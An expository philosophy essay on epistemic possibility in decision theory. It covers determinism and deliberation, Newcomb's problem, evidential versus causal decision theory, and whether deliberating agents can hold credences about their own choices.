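# Epistemic Possibility in Decision Theory: Which Causal Histories a Deliberating Agent Treats as Open

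## Beliefs, options and possible worlds in decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and values. In the usual method, the agent supposes each available act in turn, estimates how things are likely to go on that supposition, and prefers the act on which they go best. Supposing an act means considering a world that contains it, and that world has a past as well as a future. The agent therefore needs a view about which pasts to count as epistemically possible, that is, possible given what the agent believes or knows.

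The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who is watching football on a Saturday afternoon and wondering whether to fetch a beer from the fridge. His trip to the kitchen has two very different causal explanations. The near causes are the game, a slight thirst and the memory of other Saturdays, and they look more like Ted's reasons than like constraints on him. But if the laws of nature are strict enough, the state of the whole world in 1900, together with those laws, entails that Ted goes to the fridge. In that case, there is no possible world with exactly the same state in 1900 and exactly the same laws in which Ted stays on the sofa.

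Ted knows almost nothing about 1900 at that level of detail, so he cannot infer his choice from it, and he weighs both acts. When he weighs staying put, he might be considering a world with a slightly different 1900, or one with the same 1900 and a violated law. The standard theory of counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if something were otherwise) offers the same two alternatives, as McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), because under deterministic laws any difference in the present requires either a violated law or a different distant past. Which of these worlds Ted has in mind makes no difference to his decision about a beer, because nothing he cares about depends on the exact details of 1900. In other decisions, something the agent cares about does depend on such details.

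### Worlds, credences and options

A possible world is a way things could be, with every detail of its history specified. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment uses possible worlds to set out the common framework. A credence function, Cr, represents an agent's beliefs by assigning each proposition a degree of belief between 0 and 1, following the rules of probability. Cr distributes probability over the worlds that are epistemically possible for the agent, and the agent is certain of a proposition when it holds at all of them. The options are mutually exclusive propositions describing the acts the agent is choosing between. A value function, V, assigns each world a number, and Kment groups all the worlds with the same value into a single outcome.

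Most decision theories then share one formula. The utility of an option A, meaning how choiceworthy A is, is

U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O), summed over the outcomes O.

Here Cr_A(O) is the agent's credence in O on the supposition that she does A. A rational agent picks an option with the highest utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ted assigns a utility of 10 to getting a beer without missing a goal, −20 to getting a beer and missing a goal, and 0 to staying put. If he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a goal while he is in the kitchen, fetching the beer has a utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, so he should go.

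The formula doesn't specify what it is to suppose an act, and the two main theories disagree about this. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option is as good as the outcomes it is evidence for. In EDT, Cr_A(O) is the ordinary conditional probability Cr(O | A), which is the credence in O and A together divided by the credence in A. To suppose A, the agent discards every world in which she does not do A and rescales her credences in the rest. This works only if her credence in A is above zero.

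Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option is as good as the outcomes it can be expected to bring about. Its defenders object that conditional probability reflects all correlations, including those that aren't causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but doesn't affect it. Causal decision theorists therefore want Cr_A to reflect only what A would promote.

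The two theories therefore treat the past differently. If Ted is certain that his choice follows from the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, conditioning on his staying put rules out every world in which that state and the laws lead him to go to the kitchen, so his credences about 1900 shift. On the usual versions of CDT, those credences do not change, because Ted is sure that nothing he does now influences 1900.

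### Epistemic possibility and its neighbours

On Kment's definition, a proposition is epistemically possible for an agent when nothing the agent is certain of rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* starts more generally from a body of information, which may be one person's knowledge, a community's, or even what a community could find out. In an example it takes from Ian Hacking, the mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes in working from an old log and concludes that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A careful reading of the log would have shown that the lost ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Nothing the mate is certain of excludes the bay, yet many people want to say that he was wrong and that the wreck could not have been there. Kment's narrower standard is the natural one for evaluating a choice, since the mate has to decide where to dive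 with the beliefs he has.

Epistemic possibility varies between people and over time, but metaphysical possibility does not. A proposition is metaphysically possible if it is true in some way the world could have been, whatever anyone believes. A proposition can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates this with gold. On a widely held view, gold could not have had any atomic number but 79, yet before the chemistry was known, nobody had grounds to exclude 78. Conversely, there could have been no human beings, though no human being can seriously entertain the thought that there are none.

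Something is nomically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. Travel faster than light, for example, is nomically impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether the laws could have been different, and so about whether a world with faster-than-light travel is metaphysically possible.

Ability is harder to explain as compatibility with a set of facts, because it also seems to require a reliable connection between wanting to do something and doing it. On the compatibility account, "Ted can stay on the sofa" would mean that his staying is compatible with some relevant facts, much as "hydrangeas can grow here" means that their growing is compatible with the soil and climate. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz tests this account on Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Her dialling the right digits is compatible with the facts about her hands and the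 lock, but most people would still hesitate to say that she can open the safe.

These notions give different results for Ted, who is about to go to the fridge. Staying put is epistemically possible for him. It is also possible under the laws, which permit worlds where someone just like him stays, though the state of the world in 1900 is different there. It is impossible given both the laws and the actual state of the world in 1900. Whether he is able to stay is part of the old dispute about free will, on which Kment's theory of choice is neutral.

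The difficulty for decision theory arises when an agent combines acts with pasts. Ted can regard both "1900 was such as to send me to the fridge" and "I stay on the sofa" as epistemically possible. But a little reasoning shows that they are not compossible, meaning they cannot both be true. If Ted weighs each option against every past he takes seriously, some of the combinations he considers will be impossible.

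### Determinism and the predetermined choice

Determinism is the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. "The way things are" has to include distant things as well as nearby ones. Suppose someone lingers outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier, that starlight was still outside the solar system, so no description of the solar system alone at that date could have entailed what she did.

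Determinism is often confused with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If Ted were fated to get a beer, he would get it even if he decided against it, whereas in a deterministic world he gets the beer because he decides to fetch it. A deterministic world can also be unpredictable, because small differences in starting conditions can grow so fast that no finite observer inside it could calculate its future, and parts of an indeterministic world might be easy to forecast.

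For someone making a decision, whether determinism is true matters less than whether that particular choice is predetermined. A choice is predetermined if facts outside the agent's causal influence, most obviously the past and the laws of nature, necessitate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world where, once in a thousand years, particles appear from nowhere somewhere within a vast region of space. Determinism is false in that world, but nearly every choice made there has sufficient conditions going back centuries, and its inhabitants have as much reason to wonder about their freedom as they would under strict determinism. Similarly, an uncaused event in a distant galaxy, or in Ted's own kitchen an hour after the game, wouldn't make his choice any less predetermined. Only a gap in the causes of the choice itself could do that.

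Ted can be unsure whether there is such a gap and can assign a credence to its existence. Kment argues that this credence should affect how an agent evaluates her options. If Kment is right, the question matters for practical decisions, even those of people with no interest in free will.

### Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT agree about the beer, as they do about most ordinary decisions. The case that separates them is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it and an opaque box that contains either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted her choice. If the oracle predicted one-boxing, the opaque box contains the million; if the oracle predicted two-boxing,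 it is empty. The player knows all this. She also knows that her choice has no influence on the prediction, and whichever option she supposes, she is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is correct. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If value equals money, the EDT calculation runs as follows:

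- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So on EDT the player should take one box, which has a much higher expected value than taking both. The player should still take one box if the oracle were much less accurate, because with these payoffs one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the player's confidence in the prediction is above 50.05 per cent.

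Many philosophers reject that answer because of the dominance argument. The player's act makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, two-boxing pays a thousand dollars more than one-boxing. An option that does better whatever the facts are dominates its rival, and one should prefer a dominating option. So the player should take both boxes.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the act makes no difference. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. This argument has the same form, but its conclusion is silly because studying affects whether he passes. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9. Then studying has an expected utility of 80, and not studying has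 one of 30. Dominance reasoning is safe only where the act cannot influence the states of the world, and CDT's supporters hold that Newcomb's problem meets this condition.

A related argument, which Kment also traces to Nozick, appeals to what the player would prefer if she knew more. If she could see into the opaque box, she would prefer two-boxing whatever she saw there. She knows this without looking, and it seems reasonable for her to defer to her better-informed self.

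The CDT calculation gives the same result. Write p for the player's credence that the opaque box is full. Because her choice cannot affect the contents, p is the same on either supposition:

- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever p is. Robert Stalnaker proposed the underlying idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He suggested replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis's 1981 version does not use probabilities of such conditionals. It divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present act, and weights each by her unconditional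 credence in it. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do".

The usual complaint against two-boxers is that they end up poorer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. On their view, it may well be wise to become disposed to one-box before the oracle makes its prediction, but once the prediction is made, taking both boxes gains the player an extra thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Howard Sobel held this view even for a player who is certain the oracle is right. That case is harder for CDT than the reply suggests. Such a player is certain that nobody leaves with 1,001,000, so worlds in which she takes both boxes and finds the million are no longer epistemically possible for her, yet the causal calculation still counts that payoff in favour of two-boxing.

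The tension does not arise with a 99 per cent reliable oracle, because every pairing of an act with a prediction remains possible. It returns if the player suspects that her choice is predetermined, and it is decisive in a set of bets on the past and on the laws of nature that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised as objections to CDT. This raises three questions. Which acts can an agent treat as open if something beyond her influence may already necessitate one of them? Which pasts can she treat as open while she weighs an act that some of them exclude? Does this openness come from the causal order itself or from the limits of what she knows about her own causes?

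## When a course of action counts as open to a deliberating agent

Some philosophers hold that it is inconsistent to deliberate while believing in determinism. In this debate, deliberating means reasoning about which of several incompatible acts to do, in order to decide. Suppose Ted is deliberating about whether to go to the fridge or stay on the sofa, and he believes that his choice is predetermined. On this view, he believes both that he can do either act and that he can do only one of them.

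Richard Taylor argued along these lines in the 1960s, and Peter van Inwagen gave an influential version in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and believes that she can do B.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only one of them.
3. So anyone who deliberates, believes in determinism and sees what follows from it has inconsistent beliefs.

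Kapitan (1986) reports in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* that van Inwagen thought people who reject free will contradict themselves "with every deliberate word and act". Hector-Neri Castañeda, who also thought that agents presuppose their own freedom, remarked that if the presupposition is false, the universe is "ugly", because people must assume a falsehood to deliberate.

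Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, answers with an example from his own life. One morning he deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather and whom he might see, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He is surer that he did both than he is of any philosophical argument to the contrary. His opponents can grant both facts and reply that he deliberated irrationally, since rational deliberation requires consistent beliefs about the matter being decided. Whether they are right depends on the premises of their argument.

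### Testing the premises

Even if both premises are true, the contradiction is less direct than it looks. A determinist believes that, whatever she is going to do, earlier conditions necessitate it. Kapitan points out that this belief is not about any particular act. At a fork in a path, she believes neither that earlier conditions necessitate her going left nor that they necessitate her going right. So she doesn't take any single act to be both determined and undetermined.

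Kapitan also warns against confusing the lack of a belief with belief in its opposite. A deliberator usually has no belief that she will go left, and so no belief that anything determines her to go left. It doesn't follow that she believes that nothing determines her to go left.

He concedes, though, that her beliefs do contradict each other if the first premise is strong enough. Suppose she believes that she will take one of the options, and that for each option, nothing in the past or present fixes whether she will take it. This commits her to thinking that her coming act is undetermined, which she denies as a determinist. The argument therefore depends on what "can" means in its first premise.

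Van Inwagen defends the second premise with a formal argument, part of which appears in *van Inwagen on Free Will*. It concerns J, who did not raise his hand at time T. If determinism is true, the state of the world before J's birth, together with the laws of nature, entails the state of the world at T, in which J's hand stays down. J could have raised his hand only if he could have made it false that the world was in that state. Van Inwagen argues that J would then have had to make false either a truth about the world before his birth or a law of nature, and that nobody can do either.

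Compatibilists about free will reject this conclusion, and the dispute continues. *No Easy Compatibilism* discusses three attempts to escape determinism's threat without giving up anything intuitive, including Ned Markosian's appeal to the fundamental role of agents as causes. For the question about deliberation, it is enough that a reasonable person could be a compatibilist. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, argues that a determinist who believes she still has real alternatives is not being inconsistent, and that her belief can be rational even if it is false. He therefore directs the argument instead at "leeway sceptics", who think they lack real alternatives whenever they face a choice. Caruso would have to answer this version, since he denies that people have free will.

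The first premise concerns what a deliberator believes about her options, which may differ from the options she has. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) describes John, who is in a locked room and is deliberating about whether to leave. Van Inwagen calls a future open when the agent is able to bring it about, so leaving is not open to John in that sense. But John can still deliberate about leaving because he doesn't know that the door is locked.

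Van Inwagen thinks that deliberating about whether to leave reveals a positive belief that one can leave. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* argues that he and the many philosophers who followed him are wrong. In Chevarie-Cossette's counterexample, James is deciding whether to take Oxford Street or Divinity Street to work. He doesn't believe that either street is clear, but he has no reason to think that one is blocked, so he assumes that both are available and chooses between them. This seems rational. Chevarie-Cossette replaces van Inwagen's premise with the weaker one that a rational deliberator must not believe that one of her options is unavailable to her, even if she doesn't know which one. The weaker premise is still a problem for leeway sceptics, because they do believe that one of their options is unavailable.

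### Openness relative to what the agent takes for granted

One can also resist the argument by accepting that deliberators regard each option as possible, but interpreting that possibility as epistemic. Kapitan develops this idea through a hiker at a fork in a path. When a companion asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to choose left or right, the hiker says no, and adds that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes "as far as I can tell" literally. The hiker's beliefs leave the choice undecided, which is compatible with causes he knows nothing about.

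Kapitan calls an act contingent relative to a set of conditions when neither doing it nor not doing it follows from them. On his definition, an agent presumes that an act A is open to her if and only if:

- she presumes that she would do A if she chose to, and only if she chose to; and
- she presumes that A is contingent relative to any set of her own beliefs.

"Presumes" is deliberately loose and includes things an agent takes for granted but couldn't put into words. Several acts form a range of open alternatives for her when she presumes that each is open and that she can't do all of them.

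Kapitan uses the example of Nadia, a customer choosing among 33 flavours in an ice cream shop, to show that an action isn't open to an agent just because she believes she would do it if she chose to. Nadia believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, knows that it would give her a horrible rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is not an open option for her, because her own beliefs imply that she won't have it.

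Suppose an astrologer tells Nadia that the stars have already determined that she will not choose a certain flavour, without telling her which, and she believes him. If deliberating required her to think that nothing determines her choice, she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this absurd, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get whichever flavour she chooses. For each of the 32 flavours, nothing she believes implies that she will choose it or that she won't. Kapitan holds that the same is true if she thinks her choice of exactly one flavour is already determined, though he admits that intuitions clash here and that experimental psychology might have to settle it.

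The version with one forbidden flavour is easier to accept than the fully deterministic one. Chevarie-Cossette agrees that someone with a hundred options can deliberate rationally if she thinks only one is blocked, but denies that she can if she thinks only one is available. A leeway sceptic in the ice cream shop thinks 31 of the 32 flavours are unavailable, so the astrologer's first prediction doesn't show that the sceptic can deliberate.

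Derk Pereboom's account, in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), relies on what is settled for the agent. Caruso quotes his definition: a proposition is settled for an agent when "she believes it and disregards any uncertainty she has that it is true", for instance for the purpose of deliberation. To deliberate rationally among several acts, an agent must meet these requirements for each act A:

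- she is not certain that she will do A, and not certain that she won't; and
- either her doing A is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it isn't, she doesn't believe that it is inconsistent.

The last clause allows for oversights. Suppose Ted takes it as settled that he will spend no more than £12 on beer, and wonders whether to buy three bottles at £4.50 each. Buying them is inconsistent with his limit, but he can rationally consider it until he realizes that they cost £13.50 in total. He must then give up either the purchase or the limit.

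On Pereboom's view, a deliberating agent can't be certain what she will choose, but she can have credences between 0 and 1 about which act she will perform. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks such credences have no useful role in deliberation.

### Leaving out beliefs and leaving out worlds

Kapitan and Pereboom both judge an option against something other than the agent's complete set of beliefs and certainties, but their approaches have opposite effects on what counts as possible.

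In Kapitan's example, Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2.44 he has forgotten the plan and starts to wonder whether to play golf at three. When his secretary reminds him of the plan a minute later, he readily accepts it, so he hadn't abandoned it. His beliefs, taken together, rule out golf, but he is still deliberating about it, and any definition of openness has to allow for that. Kapitan therefore makes openness depend on what Hawkins takes himself to believe at the time. Leaving out the bowling plan adds worlds in which he plays golf to the set of possibilities.

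James keeps all his beliefs but plans his route using a smaller set of possibilities than they allow. He isn't certain that Oxford Street is clear, so worlds in which it is blocked are epistemically possible for him, but he leaves them out. Pereboom's settled propositions narrow the set in the same way, since an agent who disregards her uncertainty about a proposition leaves out worlds she hasn't ruled out.

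Leaving out beliefs can open an act that the agent's full beliefs exclude, while leaving out worlds can close an act that is epistemically possible. Suppose James takes it for granted that he will arrive by nine, so he leaves out the worlds where he is late. If he knows that only Oxford Street is quick enough, Divinity Street is no longer open to him, although he isn't certain that he will be on time. Both procedures could be called "restricted epistemic possibility", so anyone who uses the phrase needs to say which one they mean.

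A determinist doesn't need either procedure to keep her options open. Some of the pasts Ted hasn't ruled out lead to the fridge, and others lead to the sofa. Kapitan's and Pereboom's definitions require only that each act fit with at least one of those pasts. They don't specify which pasts Ted should consider when he estimates how well an act would turn out, so an agent can satisfy either definition and still not know how to evaluate her options.

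### The two doors

Van Inwagen's best-known example suggests that epistemic openness isn't enough for rational deliberation. An agent is in a room with two doors. She believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. Van Inwagen asks readers to imagine her deliberating about which door to leave by.

Almost everyone in the debate thinks that the agent can't rationally deliberate about which door to open, though Chevarie-Cossette names Karen Nielsen as an exception. Dana Nelkin, whom Caruso quotes, observes that the agent can deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open. Yet leaving by either door satisfies Pereboom's openness condition. For each door, she isn't certain that she will leave by it or that she won't, and leaving by it is consistent with everything she takes as settled.

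This is awkward for anyone who defends determinists who deliberate, because a determinist with Caruso's views seems to be in the same position. She thinks all but one of her options are closed, and she doesn't know which one is open.

In response, Pereboom adds a condition about the efficacy of deliberation. To deliberate rationally between A and B, an agent must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge A best, then under normal conditions she would do A on that basis, and she must believe the same about B. The agent in the room cannot believe this about both doors, because she knows that choosing the locked one wouldn't get her out. Ted can believe it about both of his options, because even if the state of the world in 1900 necessitates his going to the fridge, it may still be true that he would stay on the sofa if he judged that best. Kapitan's requirement that the agent would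 do A if and only if she chose to has the same result in both cases.

Nelkin holds that a rational deliberator is committed to thinking that she can make a difference by deliberating, so that her deliberation explains which option she takes. In the room, an explanation of why she left by the left door would have to include her luck that it was the unlocked one. A determinist can accept that earlier events explain her deliberation and still think that her deliberation explains her act. Chevarie-Cossette notes that Nelkin thinks a conditional reading of "can" may best capture this commitment. On that reading, an agent can do A if she would do it, given that she chose to.

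Pereboom's condition is slightly too strong. James can deliberate about taking Oxford Street even though he doesn't believe that choosing it would get him to work by that route, since it might be blocked. Chevarie-Cossette suggests requiring only that the agent not believe her decision would be ineffective. This amended condition still excludes the agent in the room and still allows a determinist to deliberate.

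His main objection, however, is that efficacy doesn't save the leeway sceptic. Deliberation aims at a decision, and he argues that nobody can rationally decide to do what she believes she cannot do. "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot" sounds as defective as "It's raining but I don't know it is". His explanation is that decisions are for planning, and a plan is bad if it includes a step the planner thinks is impossible.

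He then considers Skye, a leeway sceptic who is deciding whether to run or swim and believes that one of these is impossible for her. She decides to run, then forms the belief that she will run, and infers from this that she can. Between the decision and the inference, she has decided on something that, for all she believes, she may well be unable to do. The gap can last much longer if, for example, she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go. Someone who believes in alternatives can think "I may not go, but I can", whereas for Skye, suspecting that she won't go amounts to suspecting that she can't.

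Skye might reply that a decision needs only to be effective, and that she would run if she decided to. Chevarie-Cossette answers that she is now using the conditional reading of "can". On that reading she can also swim, so she has alternatives and her scepticism is false. She could use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for moral responsibility, but he calls this ad hoc, because people exercise their freedom most clearly when they deliberate.

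This objection is not decisive. Skye can accept that she would swim if she decided to, and use that fact in planning, without calling it an ability in the sense that matters for blame. The sentence "I shall swim, though I cannot" may be wrong only because "cannot" normally implies that deciding to swim would achieve nothing. Chevarie-Cossette expects readers to find his account of deliberation more convincing than his argument against leeway sceptics.

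Nielsen's example of a climber is also a challenge to the idea that a deliberator must think her options are available. The climber's hand is stuck under a boulder, and her only hope of survival is to cut it off with a pocket knife. She doubts that she could do it, but it would be irrational not to consider it. Chevarie-Cossette replies that doubting one's ability is different from believing that one lacks it. He suggests that if the climber does believe she can't do it, she could decide on something smaller, such as making one cut. Alternatively, the stakes may make that belief irrational, or her deliberation may be useful to her but still break a norm of rationality.

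### A deliberator who expects manipulation

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still can't explain how a case where deliberating would be irrational differs from the cases where he allows it. Yishai Cohen tried to show something similar in 2018 with an example that Caruso sets out in detail. Betty has two buttons in front of her. The left button gives her $1,000, and the right button gives the money to Oxfam. She has debts and would like the money, but she knows Oxfam would spend it on people who are far worse off.

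Betty also believes a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will make her slightly more or slightly less selfish, which will cause her to press the button they selected. She doesn't know which button that is. Cohen stipulates that she satisfies both of Pereboom's conditions. Each button is open relative to her beliefs, and she thinks she would press whichever she judged best. But Cohen holds that she can't rationally deliberate about which to press.

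He supports this with a principle. Roughly, nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to permit an event if she believes that someone else's act will be sufficient for it and that she can't contribute to that act. For example, Alex is watching a billiards match on television, and the player's next shot will pocket one of two balls. Alex can't influence the shot, so he can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit either ball to go in. The same applies to Betty, who can't influence the neuroscientists.

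Cohen then changes the story step by step. In the next version, the neuroscientists programmed Betty at the beginning of her life. In the one after that, there are no neuroscientists, and her community's training practices shaped how she reasons. In the last, there is only ordinary determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between any two neighbouring versions, and concludes that if Betty can't deliberate in the first, no determinist can deliberate.

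One kind of reply is to accept that Betty can't deliberate when she expects the neuroscientists to interfere, and to look for a relevant difference between the cases. Perhaps it matters that other people intend her to press a particular button, or that they interfere so invasively. Caruso prefers to say that Betty can deliberate in all four versions. Alex's decisions have no effect on the billiard balls, but Betty's decision affects which button she presses, because the neuroscientists get their result through her deliberation. Caruso therefore requires that the causal chain leading to an act pass through the agent's own decision-making, as it does in Betty's case.

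Cohen foresaw that someone might exempt the agent's own decisions from his principle and called the exemption ad hoc, but it seems better motivated than that. The case of the two doors already suggests that deliberation is pointless when it doesn't affect the outcome, and the same explanation fits Alex's case. Cohen also thinks that deliberation and moral responsibility require the same kind of control, so manipulation threatens both or neither. But Caruso thinks manipulation like this would undermine Betty's moral responsibility and still leave her able to deliberate about what to do.

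The example is less clear than either of them suggests. Cohen says that the neuroscientists don't alter Betty's final judgement about what she has most reason to do. But if they still fix which button she presses, she may judge one button best and press the other. Unless "normal conditions" excludes their interference, she has reason to doubt that her act would follow her judgement, and so she may fail Pereboom's efficacy condition after all. If they instead control her choice by changing her judgement, she satisfies the condition but has reason to distrust how strongly the money attracts her. She could take that into account when she weighs her debts against the needs of the people Oxfam would help.

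## Whether an agent can predict the choice it is making

Ted knows his own habits, so before the match starts he might be 70 per cent confident that he will go to the fridge at some point. It is less clear whether he can keep that credence while he is deciding whether to go. Philosophers use the term "act credence" for a deliberating agent's credence that she will choose a given option.

In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn argued that agents have no credences about their own acts. Levi later defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that most defenders apply it only to the choice an agent is making now, so the agent could still predict what it will do next Saturday.

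The slogan can express three different claims:

- No certainty: a deliberating agent is neither certain that she will choose a particular option nor certain that she won't.
- No credence: a deliberating agent has no degree of belief at all, high or low, that she will choose a particular option.
- No use: whatever act credences an agent has, she shouldn't use them to work out how good her options are.

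If Ted is 70 per cent confident that he will go to the fridge, he satisfies the no-certainty claim but violates the no-credence claim. He can also satisfy the no-use claim if he ignores the 70 per cent when deciding whether a beer is worth missing a goal.

The no-certainty claim is the least controversial, and Pereboom includes it in his conditions for rational deliberation. Levi prefers a slightly weaker version, which requires every option to remain a serious possibility for the agent. He thinks a serious possibility can have a probability of zero. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could never settle at one half, even though the probability of this is zero.

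The no-credence claim also affects what agents can believe about other things. Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem, with her 99 per cent confidence in the oracle, also has a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. The rules of probability then fix her credence that she will take one box:

Cr(one box) = (Cr(full) − Cr(full | both)) / (Cr(full | one box) − Cr(full | both)) = (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5

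So if the player has no credence about her choice, she can't have one about the contents of the box either. But CDT weights the payoffs by her credence about the contents, so Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. A causal decision theorist can reply that the player doesn't need this credence because two-boxing dominates, but this reply fails in problems where no option dominates.

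EDT usually defines conditional credence in terms of credences in acts, so it seems to face a problem too. But Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have conditional credences without having credences in the acts themselves. Frank Ramsey also thought this was possible.

### Betting on one's own act

The main arguments for the no-credence claim depend on the assumption that an agent's credences determine which bets she will accept. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. On this assumption, her credence in rain is also 0.45.

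Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is on one's own act. Suppose going to the fridge is worth 4 units less to Ted than staying on the sofa. A friend offers him a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if he goes. If he takes the bet and goes, he gains 5, which more than makes up for the 4 he loses by leaving the sofa. Now suppose the bet costs 4 and pays 6 instead. The ratio of price to payout is still two thirds, but the gain is only 2, so the bet isn't worth taking. Ted's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not on the ratio. He therefore has no betting rate for going to the fridge, and if credences are betting rates, he has no credence that he will go either.

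Rabinowicz, who reconstructs the argument with these prices, objects that the argument assumes Ted will go to the fridge if he accepts the first bet. Accepting a bet on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. If Ted were certain of his own rationality, he could be sure he would follow through, but he could also work out in advance which option he will choose, which conflicts with the no-certainty claim.

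A more careful version of the argument doesn't need this assumption. When the friend offers the bet, Ted becomes more confident that he will go to the fridge, because he now has an extra reason to go. A betting rate can't measure a credence if offering the bet changes it.

But this also applies to bets about next Saturday, and Levi wants to allow predictions about future choices. We could avoid this problem by supposing that Ted will forget the bet as soon as he accepts it, so that it can't influence him on Saturday. That supposition doesn't help with his present choice, because he decides about the bet and the beer at the same moment and has no time to forget.

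Rabinowicz accepts that deliberating agents have no ordinary betting rates for their options. He concludes that credences aren't always betting rates, since a credence measures how strongly someone believes something. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thinks act credences are hard to measure, but that this doesn't make them incoherent.

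Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure them in principle. Ted commits to a price for a bet that he will go to the fridge, without knowing whether he will have to buy or sell the bet, so the commitment gives him no extra reason to go or to stay. Suppose his credence in going is 0.45 and the bet pays 200 if he goes. At a price of 80, buying has an expected gain of 10 and selling has an expected loss of 10. If he has no idea which he will have to do, and judges the commitment by the worse of the two, he will accept only a price of 90, where neither has an expected loss. Dividing that price by 200 gives his credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare and that the method isn't practical.

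Whether the no-credence claim is true depends on what a credence is. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that it is true in Ramsey's theory, which defines credences by an agent's choices among gambles. A gamble on whether the agent will accept another gamble just adds a prize to one of her options, so her response shows which prizes she prefers, not what she expects to do.

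### Certainty and the menu of options

Levi's own argument connects act credences with certainty, and certainty with which options are available:

1. If an agent is certain that she won't choose an option, that option isn't available to her.
2. If she has act credences that match her betting rates, she is certain that she will choose one of the best options.
3. So only the best options are available to her.
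4. In that case, the principles of rational choice never exclude any available option, and there is nothing for them to do.
5. Since those principles are supposed to exclude some available options, she shouldn't have such credences.

The second step again relies on a bet. Suppose Ted prefers to stay on the sofa, and his friend offers a bet that pays 10 if he stays. Even if the bet costs 9.99, Ted can buy it, stay and gain 0.01. He should be willing to pay anything up to 10, so his betting rate for staying is 1. If this is also his credence, he is certain that he will stay, and going to the fridge is no longer an available option.

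Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate unless she is sure she will change lanes. Similarly, Ted may be happy to buy the bet and stay, but unwilling to buy it for 9.99 if he thinks he might get up.

Levi answers that this misdescribes the choice. Ted controls both the bet and the act, so one of his options is to buy the bet and stay, and choosing it leaves no doubt that he will stay. If he does doubt this, he is treating his staying as outside his control and isn't deliberating about it.

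Levi seems right about what Ted controls, but that control weakens the link between the bet and a credence. Ted will pay up to 10 because he can make sure he wins. The price reflects his preference for the sofa and his control over what he does, and would be the same however likely he had thought he was to stay. Levi himself says that a betting rate in this situation doesn't reveal a degree of belief. His argument supports the claim that bets can't measure act credences, which Rabinowicz grants, but it leaves open whether agents have such credences.

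Levi's conclusion is also milder than his slogan suggests. He thinks an agent may have act credences without contradiction, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

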